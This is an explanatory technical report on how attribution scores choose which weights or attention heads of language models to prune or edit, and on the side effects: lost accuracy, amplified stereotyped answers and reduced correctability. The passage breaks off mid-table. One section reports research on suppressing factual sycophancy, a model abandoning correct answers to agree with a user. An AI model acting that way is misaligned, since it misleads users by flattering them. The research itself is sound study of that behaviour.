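# Side effects of editing or pruning AI models based on attribution scores

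## How attribution scores are computed and used to choose what to change

An attribution score estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output or measure of error on a given set of examples. Engineers score parts across the whole model and use the ranking to decide which to delete, retrain or suppress. Some want a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware, while others want to remove something specific, such as toxic language, private data, an outdated fact or a visual concept. In both cases the scores are estimates, and a part that scores as useless or harmful may also support abilities the engineers want to keep.

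A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Most language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In this report, a "component" is any part of a model that an engineer can score and change, from a single weight to a whole layer. The choice of component affects how much computation is needed, because a mid-sized language model has billions of weights but only about a thousand attention heads.

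### Measuring what a removal does

The most direct score comes from ablation, which means removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. The experimenter runs the model with and without the component and compares the loss L, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse:

effect of c = L(c removed) − L(c intact)

A positive result means that the model got worse. According to *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), the result depends on the value that replaces the missing component, and it can change completely if the experimenter retrains the model after the removal. The measurement can also take too much computation. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, a method for pruning (permanently deleting) weights, point out that measuring m connections one at a time takes m + 1 passes over the data, which is practical for a thousand heads but not for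 billions of weights.

Activation patching replaces the zero with a more natural value. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance the same sentence with a name swapped, then repeats the clean run with one activation a overwritten by its value a′ from the corrupted run:

effect of a = L(clean prompt, with a′ in place of a) − L(clean prompt)

L can be any metric of interest, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. Patching, also called causal tracing, has also been used to choose which layers to edit when changing facts. Its results are not interchangeable with those of zeroing. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two on the same parts of a model and found that their effect sizes differed substantially in all five test instances. Patching isolates what differs between two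 prompts, whereas zeroing also removes whatever the component contributed to both.

### Estimating it from gradients

Patching still needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids this with a gradient, the rate at which L changes as an activation moves by a tiny amount:

effect of a ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The formula extends the slope at a in a straight line to a′. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) computed these estimates for every connection between components using two forward passes and one backward pass. They also checked the estimates against real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates matched the measured effects weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the true curve bent away from the straight line. Even so, ranking connections by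 these estimates recovered the known subnetworks across three tasks better overall than a much slower method built on real patching. Attribution patching is therefore better for narrowing down the candidate connections than for measuring their effects, and Syed and colleagues recommend running the slower method on the connections that remain.

Gradient-based scores fail in some predictable ways. If L is at a minimum on the unedited model, every gradient is zero and so is every score. *AtP* (2024) identifies two further causes of false negatives, meaning components that matter but score near zero. One is saturated attention, where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, so a tiny nudge changes nothing although a large one would. The other is a component whose positive and negative effects cancel in the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all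 heads with the gradient estimate, flagging those with unreliable scores, and computing a second-order correction only for them.

Scores that take little compute can predict the damage from single removals well. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tested a different score, based on how strongly components interact, against 156 measured knockouts in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia language model. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.86 for effects on attention and 0.90 for effects on the layer's neurons.

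The same straight-line argument applies to weights. Deleting a weight θ changes it by −θ, so the predicted change in loss is the size of that step times the slope:

change in L ≈ −θ · ∂L/∂θ

SNIP uses this estimate. Lee and colleagues multiplied each weight by an imaginary gate, set to 1 when open and 0 when shut, and took the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes this derivative as θ · ∂L/∂θ. One forward and one backward pass give it for all weights. With zero patched in instead of a′, attribution patching becomes −a · ∂L/∂a, the same calculation on activations. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers have rediscovered and renamed this calculation more than once; "input times gradient" is the older name.

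Whether to keep the score's sign depends on the purpose. Lee and colleagues dropped it because they were pruning untrained networks and wanted to keep any connection that could move the loss in either direction. The sign is essential for suppressing a behaviour, because ranking by absolute value would put weights that promote the behaviour and weights that suppress it together at the top of the list. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, computed the loss L on harmful answers and kept the sign of θ · ∂L/∂θ. A negative value marks a weight whose deletion should make the harmful answer less likely, and a positive value marks one that suppresses the answer.

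### Wanda and layer-wise relevance propagation

Wanda needs no gradient at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score a weight by its size times the size of the signal that flows through it:

score = |w| · ‖x‖₂

The second factor is the norm of the input activation, the square root of its summed squares over all words in the calibration set (the examples on which the scores are computed). Sun and colleagues then compare each weight only with the others that feed the same neuron, and delete the lowest-scoring share in each group. They designed the score against pruning by magnitude, which deletes the smallest weights and ignores their inputs. The difference shows in a neuron with three inputs, here with a single word as the calibration set and an output equal to the sum of the products:

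| Weight | Activation | Magnitude score | Wanda score | Output after deletion (3.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.5 first, which removes 2.0 from the neuron's output. Wanda deletes the weight of 3 first, which removes 0.3. On a single word, the gradient estimate ranks the three weights in the same order as Wanda, because it multiplies Wanda's product of weight and input by a factor common to all three, the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. If nothing downstream uses the neuron, this factor is zero and so are all three gradient scores, but the Wanda scores stay at 0.3, 2 and 1 because Wanda omits the factor. Wanda measures how much a weight matters to its own neuron, so it is stable and takes little compute, but it is only loosely tied to any particular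 behaviour.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output to be explained. It treats the value of that output as a stock of relevance and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, its input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is activation times weight and zⱼ is the sum of all such products entering j. In the example, the weights of 3, 0.5 and 1 receive 9, 61 and 30 percent of the neuron's relevance. The shares add up to the whole, a property that *RelP* (2025) describes as relevance conservation. For a single weight, the share passed along it serves as the score. The division can cause trouble when contributions cancel: inputs of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, and their shares come out at 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator,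 which prevents division by zero but leaves large opposing shares in place.

RelP combines LRP with attribution patching. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the activation difference by a gradient, but it computes that gradient with LRP-style rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives both formulas in the same notation.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer et al., 2025) compared LRP with Wanda on the small language model TinyLlama. Wanda's score distributions barely changed when the calibration set was cut to a single text. LRP's varied more, and pruning with LRP was unstable on small calibration sets. But LRP concentrated importance on fewer weights, which helps engineers look for the source of a specific behaviour. Unlike Wanda, LRP can also score an attention head as a unit.

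### Deleting the bottom of the list or the top

Any of these scores can be used to compress a model or to correct its behaviour, and Hatefi and colleagues use one pipeline for both. To compress a model, they score its components on general text and delete the lowest-ranked ones. To correct a model, they score its components on prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, and look for components to delete among the highest-ranked.

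Compression and suppression are harmed by different mistakes. In compression, the harm comes from false negatives, which remove components that scored near zero but mattered. In suppression, a false negative leaves part of the unwanted behaviour in place. Collateral damage in suppression (the loss of abilities that the edit was not meant to touch) comes from components that score highly because they contribute to the behaviour, but that also serve other functions. For example, the weights that produce a toxic sentence include those for grammar, spelling and staying on topic, and scores computed on toxic text alone will rank many of them highly.

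Contrastive scores address this overlap by setting a component's importance for the unwanted behaviour against its importance for general use. Hatefi and colleagues subtract one from the other:

contrastive score = relevance on general text − relevance on unwanted text

and delete the components with the lowest values. Orgad and colleagues work with sets. They take the top fraction q of weights for harmful answers, remove from that list every weight in the top fraction p for benign tasks, and prune the rest. The two rules can disagree. Suppose a component scores 100 on toxic text and 90 on general text, and another scores 6 and 0.5. Subtraction gives −10 and −5.5, so the first component goes first, even though general text depends on it heavily. Exclusion would protect it and delete the second. Exclusion has its own weakness in the cut-off p, since a component just below the line gets no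 protection at all.

Neither rule can protect a function that is missing from the general examples. For example, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) pruned weights to reduce factual sycophancy, a model's habit of giving up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. Their pruning score was −θ · ∂L/∂θ, averaged over 512 sycophantic replies. Their preservation score was the average absolute value of the same quantity over neutral factual questions and general instructions. They protected the top 0.005 percent of weights in each matrix by preservation score, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights in the whole model with the best pruning scores.

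In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent on new questions. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, but the model also became harder to correct. When it was wrong at first and a source described as reliable gave the right answer, its shift towards that answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86 on a log-odds scale. Neither calibration set included an example of a reliable source, so the selection did nothing to protect the model's ability to accept corrections from one.

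Adding such examples might only partly help. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Some of the overlap appears to lie in the weights themselves, and protecting those weights would presumably also weaken the suppression.

### Why single scores can fail for joint deletions

All these methods score components one at a time, yet an edit usually removes many at once. For example, a network might output max(a, b), the larger of two parts, with a = b = 1. Deleting either part alone leaves the output at 1, so even measured ablation, the most direct method, gives each part a score of zero. Deleting both drops the output from 1 to 0. An engineer compressing the model would conclude from the zeros that both parts can be removed, and would destroy the output. An engineer trying to suppress the output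 would find nothing to target, and removing either part alone would have no effect.

Gradients do not reliably help. The slope of max(a, b) is undefined when a = b. With a = 1.01 and b = 1, the slope is 1 for a and 0 for b, so the linear estimate predicts that deleting a will lower the output by 1.01. The output actually falls by only 0.01, because the maximum is then b.

A smooth function with the same behaviour shows which terms are missing. The expression a + b − ab equals max(a, b) whenever each part is 0 or 1. At a = b = 1 both of its slopes are zero, so the linear estimate predicts no change from any deletion. For a loss L and a set of deleted weights, the expansion to second order reads:

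change in L ≈ −Σ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ + ½ Σ θᵢ² · Hᵢᵢ + ½ Σ θᵢθⱼ · Hᵢⱼ (last sum over i ≠ j)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The terms with Hᵢᵢ describe how the loss curves as one weight changes alone. The terms with Hᵢⱼ describe how the effect of one weight depends on another. Apply the expansion to a + b − ab and the first two sums vanish, while the last gives −1, which is exactly the loss of output from deleting both parts. (For max(a, b) itself the interaction sits in the kink, where no Taylor series applies.)

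Researchers have known about these terms since pruning began. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from around 1990, assumed that training had converged, which makes the slope of the training loss zero and removes the linear term, as *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains. The method kept the Hᵢᵢ terms and neglected the interactions between weights. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, aimed to include all of these interactions, according to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Computing the full Hessian is infeasible for large networks, and most later methods went back to treating weights as independent. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage inside each neuron, so it also neglects the interactions. Even a very small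 edit is not guaranteed to be safe because, as Shapira and colleagues note, a few deleted weights can still lie along a direction in which the loss curves sharply.

Real transformers behave like the max(a, b) example. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, three attention heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads that contribute little while the main heads work then compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

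Gong and colleagues define the interaction between two components as their joint effect minus their two single effects, which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for max(a, b). They also prove that a better formula cannot solve the problem in general. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so any score built from those quantities must rate the two equally. They instead remove the main heads first, then ablate each remaining head again and look for heads whose effect has grown. This separated the known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. However, the method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

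Interactions also make it unreliable to delete components in ranked order until the damage becomes too great. Deleting the top k components changes what the others compute, so the next deletion acts on a different network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that larger ablations therefore need not do steadily more damage. Its experiments used binary search, which assumes that damage grows steadily, to find the smallest damaging set, and the result was sometimes up to 25 components too large. Methods differ in how far they allow for these interactions. Wanda prunes one layer, then recomputes the activations that reach the next layer before scoring it. Shapira and colleagues computed every score on the original model, deleted all 1,000 weights together, and relied on testing the edited model to find the combined effect.

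### What a fair comparison needs

No score guarantees the outcome of an edit, so engineers have to test the edited model. Whatever the method, they need to check three things: what else the edit damaged, whether the removed behaviour came back, and whether choosing components by score worked better than a method that takes little compute. The behaviour may come back under inputs that the engineers had not tried, or in a relearning test, where they fine-tune the edited model and see how easily the behaviour returns. The comparison is usually with a random baseline, which makes the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen components, or a magnitude baseline, which picks components by the size of their weights alone.

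A random edit used for comparison should at least match the targeted edit in size. Matching the number of weights is not enough, because changing a thousand large weights in one layer disturbs a model more than changing a thousand small ones spread across it. Shapira and colleagues sorted the weights of each matrix into ten bins by size and drew their random weights from the same matrices and bins as the targeted ones. Orgad and colleagues also pruned a random set matched for magnitude and, separately, the weights that came next in the ranking. Neither reproduced the effect of pruning the top-ranked weights.

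Edits of equal size may suppress a behaviour by different amounts. In the sycophancy experiment, the random deletion left the flip rate at 57.4 percent and barely changed the benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scores found weights that matter for sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether editing those weights suppresses sycophancy with little damage, since an edit that doesn't affect the behaviour also tends to leave other abilities intact. To test that, an experimenter has to strengthen the weaker edit until both suppress the behaviour equally, and then compare the damage. Orgad and colleagues do something similar when they compare models before and after safety training. They vary the number of pruned weights and plot harmfulness against general ability along the whole range, because a comparison at a single point can make either model look better than it is. Gong and colleagues matched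 on damage instead. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads, kept the 16 that best resembled the real set in depth and in effect on the output, and found that removing those did not expose the known backups.

Chance affects both the choice of calibration examples and the random baseline. When Shapira and colleagues redrew their examples with new seeds, 70 to 85 percent of the selected weights stayed the same. Their random control was a single set per model. That hardly matters for a gap of 20 percentage points, but one set would not be enough to establish a difference of one or two points.

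The test examples also need to be new, because scores favour components that matter for the prompts they were computed on, including the accidental wording of those prompts. An edit judged on the same prompts will look better than it is. Settings such as p and q need separate data for the same reason, and Orgad and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set. Shapira and colleagues tested on unseen questions, on a dataset they had held out entirely, and on forms of pressure absent from the calibration set. When the user backed the wrong answer with an argument, the flip rate in Llama fell from 89.7 to 55.4 percent. The relative drop was as large as on the original wording, but the model still gave way more than half the time.

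## Compressing a general language model

Compression is the simplest use of an attribution score. The engineer isn't trying to remove any particular behaviour, so any ability the model loses is an unwanted side effect. Hatefi and colleagues tested compression on three open language models, TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, by deleting half of the weights in their linear layers without retraining.

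As in Wanda's original design, they compared each weight only with the others that feed the same neuron, which form one row of the weight matrix. They set the lowest-scoring half of every row to zero. They calibrated on 128 web texts of 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and repeated the procedure with three different draws of texts. They then measured accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

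| Score used for deletion | TinyLlama: perplexity / accuracy | Llama-2-7B: perplexity / accuracy | Llama-3-8B: perplexity / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Magnitude | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

Random guessing would score about 36 percent on this mix of two-choice and four-choice questions, so the accuracies make the damage from pruning look smaller than it is. Magnitude pruning left Llama-3-8B barely above that level. Wanda lowered the same model's accuracy by 7 points, about a quarter of its margin over guessing. The loss was uneven across tasks. Accuracy fell only from 81.2 to 78.1 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, but from 50.2 to 40.3 percent on the harder science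 questions of ARC-Challenge.

### Why weight size misleads and a simple score is enough

Magnitude pruning does not account for a weight's input. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that certain activation dimensions in large language models consistently take much larger values than the rest. Small weights attached to these dimensions can carry strong signals, but magnitude pruning deletes them first.

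How much the choice of pruning method matters depends on the model. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from the original LLaMA models. At 7 billion parameters, perplexity was 17.29 with magnitude pruning and 7.26 with Wanda. At 65 billion, the gap was smaller, with perplexities of 5.90 and 4.57.

More surprisingly, the much simpler Wanda did as well as LRP. The formulas suggest a reason. On any one token, LRP multiplies each product of weight and input by Rⱼ / zⱼ, which is the same for every weight in a row. Like the gradient estimate, LRP therefore ranks the weights in a row exactly as Wanda does on that token, and the two methods can differ only in how they combine tokens. LRP mostly adds information about which neurons matter, but row-by-row pruning discards this information because it removes half the weights in every row.

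Another experiment by Hatefi and colleagues fits this explanation. When they searched for the small subnetwork behind a single task, LRP worked best with weights ranked across the whole model, while Wanda worked best with weights ranked row by row. The compression test used row-by-row ranking, which suits Wanda. They chose it because earlier work had found that ranking across layers gave worse compressed models.

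LRP outperformed Wanda when given more calibration text. On TinyLlama, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 with 8,192 texts, compared with Wanda's 11.52 with 128. But LRP took about five seconds per text and Wanda about one, so the 0.17 improvement required roughly eleven hours of computation instead of two minutes. LRP also needed about 60 gigabytes of memory for a single text, compared with 5 for Wanda.

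Adding gradient information back to Wanda brings modest gains. *F-WANDA* (Mishra, 2026) used one backward pass to prune fewer weights from the more important neurons. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was about the same as Wanda's, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 1.6 points higher. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that another variant, Wanda++, improved perplexity by up to 32 percent. Wanda++ also optimises the pruned model's blocks to bring their outputs closer to the original, so the improvement isn't due to the scores alone.

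None of these methods makes it safe to delete much more than half of a model's weights. Hatefi and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at 60 percent. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) pruned LLaMA-7B with RIA, which also combines weights and activations. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, fell from 76.4 percent with a tenth of the weights deleted to 69.9 percent with half deleted. Deleting 60 percent lowered it to 60.7 percent, and deleting 70 percent lowered it to 30.9 percent, not far above guessing. Presumably the weights that contribute little run out, and each layer's errors feed into the next.

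### Stereotyped answers

Pruning can leave perplexity almost unchanged while individual answers change a great deal. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three chat models using three methods (random selection, magnitude and Wanda), deleting 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the weights. They then asked each version 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, five times each. Each question comes with a text too vague to determine the answer. For example, a text might mention an older and a younger job applicant, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is always "unknown", and one of the two wrong answers fits a stereotype about age, gender, race, religion or social class.

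These are the results for Wanda. The last column covers only questions to which the unpruned model never gave a stereotyped answer, and counts those to which the pruned model gave at least one.

| Model | Perplexity: unpruned, 50% deleted | Stereotyped answers: unpruned, 50%, 70% deleted | Newly stereotyped questions: 50%, 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94, 13.10 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% | 1.3%, 58.8% |
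| Mistral-7B | 4.37, 4.52 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% | 41.1%, 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44, 5.66 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% | 7.9%, 47.8% |

Mistral's result at 50 percent is worrying. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, which most engineers would accept, but its share of stereotyped answers nearly doubled. The share rose in all five categories, and on questions about race and ethnicity it went from 18.1 to 42.7 percent. Random guessing among three answers would produce a stereotype only a third of the time, so Mistral had not simply lost the ability to answer.

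Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the pruning method that best preserves fluency amplifies bias the most, but their data don't fully support this generalization. Gemma and Phi gave no more stereotyped answers on average at 50 percent pruning, although their perplexity rose far more than Mistral's. In Phi, magnitude pruning did worse than Wanda, with about a third of answers stereotyped in every category.

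With 70 percent of the weights deleted, all three models came close to the rate expected from guessing, so much of the change may be a lost ability to choose "unknown" rather than a new preference for stereotypes. Guessing can also inflate the count of newly stereotyped questions, because a model that guessed independently on each of five tries would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87 percent of the questions. Ordinary variation between runs is a smaller concern, because deleting 10 percent of the weights with Wanda changed the results on only 0.2 to 1.1 percent of the questions.

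Rath and Maliakkal suggest that the weights that help a chat model withhold judgement contribute little on general web text, which they used for calibration, so Wanda scores them as dispensable. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, this is another case of the calibration examples missing a function.

Despite the damage from pruning, Mistral still took up 14.5 gigabytes and ran no faster in this setup, because the computer stored the zeros and multiplied by them like any other number. Some Nvidia chips can exploit zeros, but only when they follow a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four weights.

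### Languages, knowledge and sentiment

If missing examples are the problem, calibrating on the kind of text the model will handle should help. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, tested this with seven languages. They deleted half of the weights of Llama 3 and of Aya 23, a model built for many languages, using Wanda and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

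Calibrating in the target language protected fluency. Pruning with Wanda raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Arabic text from 13.7 to 30.1 with Arabic calibration data, and to 44.5 with English data. Task accuracy was much less predictable. Calibrating in the target language worked best in 58 percent of the comparisons for Llama 3 and 46 percent for Aya 23.

Calibrating on the target language was sometimes the worst choice. Kurz and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune Llama-3-8B, calibrating one version on Chinese text and another on Russian. The Chinese-calibrated version predicted Chinese text better, with a perplexity of 22.3 against 32.3. But on the Chinese questions in Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, it scored only 27.7 percent, where guessing gives 25, while the Russian-calibrated version scored 45.4. These scores need some caution, because the unpruned model scored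 42.1 percent on the English questions and several pruned versions scored close to 70. The test seems to partly measure how well a model handles the question format.

Pruning hurt factual recall most, and the choice of calibration language made little difference. Kurz and colleagues asked the model questions it had to answer from memory and scored each answer's overlap with the correct one from 0 to 100. After pruning with Wanda, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 38.6 to 20.4 in English with English calibration, and from 27.0 to 6.0 in German with German calibration. With the other six calibration languages, German scores were between 5.4 and 6.6.

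Kurz and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps language-specific features but loses subtler features, shared between languages, that support knowledge and reasoning. Perplexity mostly reflects the language-specific features. Mixing all seven languages in the calibration set helped on some tasks. For example, with SparseGPT, Arabic reading comprehension reached 42.1 percent with the mixed set, compared with 36.3 percent with Arabic alone. They found no rule for predicting which mixtures would work.

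Matching the calibration data to the task is no more reliable than matching it to the language. Ding and colleagues pruned 14 models with nine calibration sets and tested them on 24 datasets. After pruning with Wanda on general web text, Llama-3-8B classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95.6 percent accuracy. When the calibration set was SST2, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment, accuracy was 50.0 percent, which is chance level. SST2 seems to be a poor calibration set in general, since accuracy on ARC-Easy also fell, from 70.1 to 40.6 percent.

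Ding and colleagues report that sentiment classification performance drops significantly under pruning, but their figures are better evidence that it is unstable. LLaMA-7B scored 50.0 percent on Yelp with only a tenth of its weights deleted, so it probably couldn't do the task in that format to begin with. They also found a neuron in a pruned model whose response to the word "badly" had fallen from 0.211 to 0.008. This could plausibly explain the errors, but one neuron's weaker response doesn't show that it caused them.

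### Which examples change

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied which individual examples account for the loss. They used two older, smaller types of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, and pruning that included training. For each setting, they trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned copies, then looked for examples where the two groups' majority answers differed.

One of their tasks, SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they deleted half of BERT's weights, chosen by the product of weight and gradient, and fine-tuned as they went, the majority answer changed on 5 percent of the SNLI examples and 10 percent of the IMDB film reviews. Average accuracy barely changed at this level of pruning for most methods, while accuracy on the changed examples fell much further.

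Part of this is true by definition, because a majority vote can only lose accuracy on examples where its answer changes. The examples where it changed tended to be longer and contain more difficult words. They also included many of the training examples that most influence what the model learns, up to 80 to 100 percent of the top group in BERT. An engineer who checks a pruned model on short, easy inputs is therefore likely to underestimate the damage.

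### Random pruning as a baseline

Hatefi and colleagues did not include random pruning in their compression test. A few years earlier, that would have been a serious gap, because random selection had proved hard to beat in small image classifiers. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined three methods that pick a subnetwork and train it from its initial random weights. SNIP and GraSP choose the connections before any training. The lottery ticket method trains the full network, keeps the largest weights and resets them to their starting values.

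Su and colleagues first computed the scores on images with shuffled pixels and random labels, and the chosen subnetworks trained just as well. They then shuffled the surviving connections within each layer, keeping only the number per layer the same, and again accuracy did not drop. They concluded that only these numbers mattered. They then wrote a simple formula that keeps fewer connections in deeper layers, and chose the connections themselves at random.

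Su and colleagues deleted 90 percent of the connections in the ResNet32 network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Random selection reached 92.97 percent accuracy, SNIP 92.81, GraSP 92.79 and lottery tickets 92.61, compared with 94.62 for the full network. When they deleted 98 percent of the connections in the larger VGG19, SNIP averaged 81.4 percent and random selection 92.5. They attribute such drops to scores that leave some layers with almost no connections.

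The finding held only for networks that restart from random weights, a limit that matters for language models. When Su and colleagues tested a method that keeps the trained weights, ResNet32 reached 94.14 percent, and shuffling the surviving weights within each layer lowered this to 92.38 percent. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search method that beats random selection even for networks at or near the start of training. Its subnetworks consistently outperform shuffled versions of themselves.

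Tropeano and colleagues found a similar divide in text models that they fine-tuned during pruning. In a BiLSTM trained from scratch, deleting 90 percent of the weights at random changed no more answers on film reviews than deleting them by score. In BERT, which starts from pretrained weights, deleting the same share at random changed 66 percent of the answers on SNLI, while deleting by the gradient-based score changed 13 percent.

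In large language models pruned without retraining, random selection fails completely. Rath and Maliakkal measured these perplexities with half of the weights deleted:

| Model | Random | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,477,545 | 54.05 | 13.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 97,849 | 6.29 | 4.52 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47,924,927 | 37.45 | 5.66 |

Deleting just 30 percent at random took Mistral to 41,554. The number of weights per layer, which explained the results in image classifiers, can't explain this gap, because Wanda deletes the same share of every layer as random selection does on average. The difference comes from which weights are deleted. A random half includes about half of the weights attached to the very large activations, and the rest of the network can't adapt without retraining. Beating random selection is therefore weak evidence for a new compression score. The important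 comparison is with Wanda, since it takes minutes to run and LRP barely improved on it.

The choice of weights matters less after retraining, though it still has some effect. Xu, Lu and colleagues (*Small LLMs*, 2026) trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, deleted half of its weights with Wanda and retrained it on 50 billion more. It averaged 68.1 percent on eight benchmarks. A network of the same shape that started from random weights averaged 61.6 percent after the same 50 billion tokens and 67.2 percent after the full 250 billion. When they removed whole layers instead of single weights, the network trained from scratch on the full amount scored higher than the pruned one, 66.2 percent to 64.4. They compared inherited weights with random starting weights, so it remains open whether a large language model pruned at random would also catch up after enough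 retraining.

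## Removing attention heads from reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. This can take thousands of tokens, which makes these models expensive to run and gives engineers good reason to shrink them. Pruning works poorly on them when the calibration set is general web text. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used this method to delete half the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 93.6 to 74.4 percent. The test also took almost six times as long, because the pruned model wrote much longer chains of thought.

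An obvious remedy is to compute the scores on reasoning problems. Attention heads are convenient for this because a model has few enough of them that researchers can ablate each one and measure the effect instead of estimating it. Estimates can be badly wrong for individual heads. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, one GPT-2 head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching.

### Causal Attribution Pruning

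Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP) in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. Their calibration set has 128 or 256 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require combining several facts) and ARC-Challenge. They zero out one attention head at a time and record how much the loss on these problems rises. They split the calibration set into three or five parts and take the median across them, because some problems produce very large jumps in loss.

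They then turn each head's score Δ into a multiplier between 1 and 10, and multiply the size of every weight in the head by it:

I(h) = 1 + 9 · (Δ(h) − Δmin) / (Δmax − Δmin)

score of a weight = |w| · I(h)

Finally, they rank all the model's weights by score and delete the lowest-scoring ones. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 in the least important head scores 0.1, so they delete the larger weight first. They also tried removing whole heads, but removing just a few of the wrong heads sharply reduced accuracy.

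About four-fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's linear layers are in the feed-forward layers rather than the attention heads. CAP gives these feed-forward weights the average multiplier of the heads in the same layer, so for most of the model, CAP is magnitude pruning with one adjustment per layer. A single extreme head can weaken that adjustment because it sets Δmax and pushes the other multipliers towards 1.

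Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. In the last three columns, the first figure is for Wanda and the second for CAP.

| Model | Measure | Unpruned | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 79.5 | 59.5 / 71.5 | 72.1 / 65.4 | 1.7 / 0.5 |
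| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 69.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 51.7 / 6.9 |
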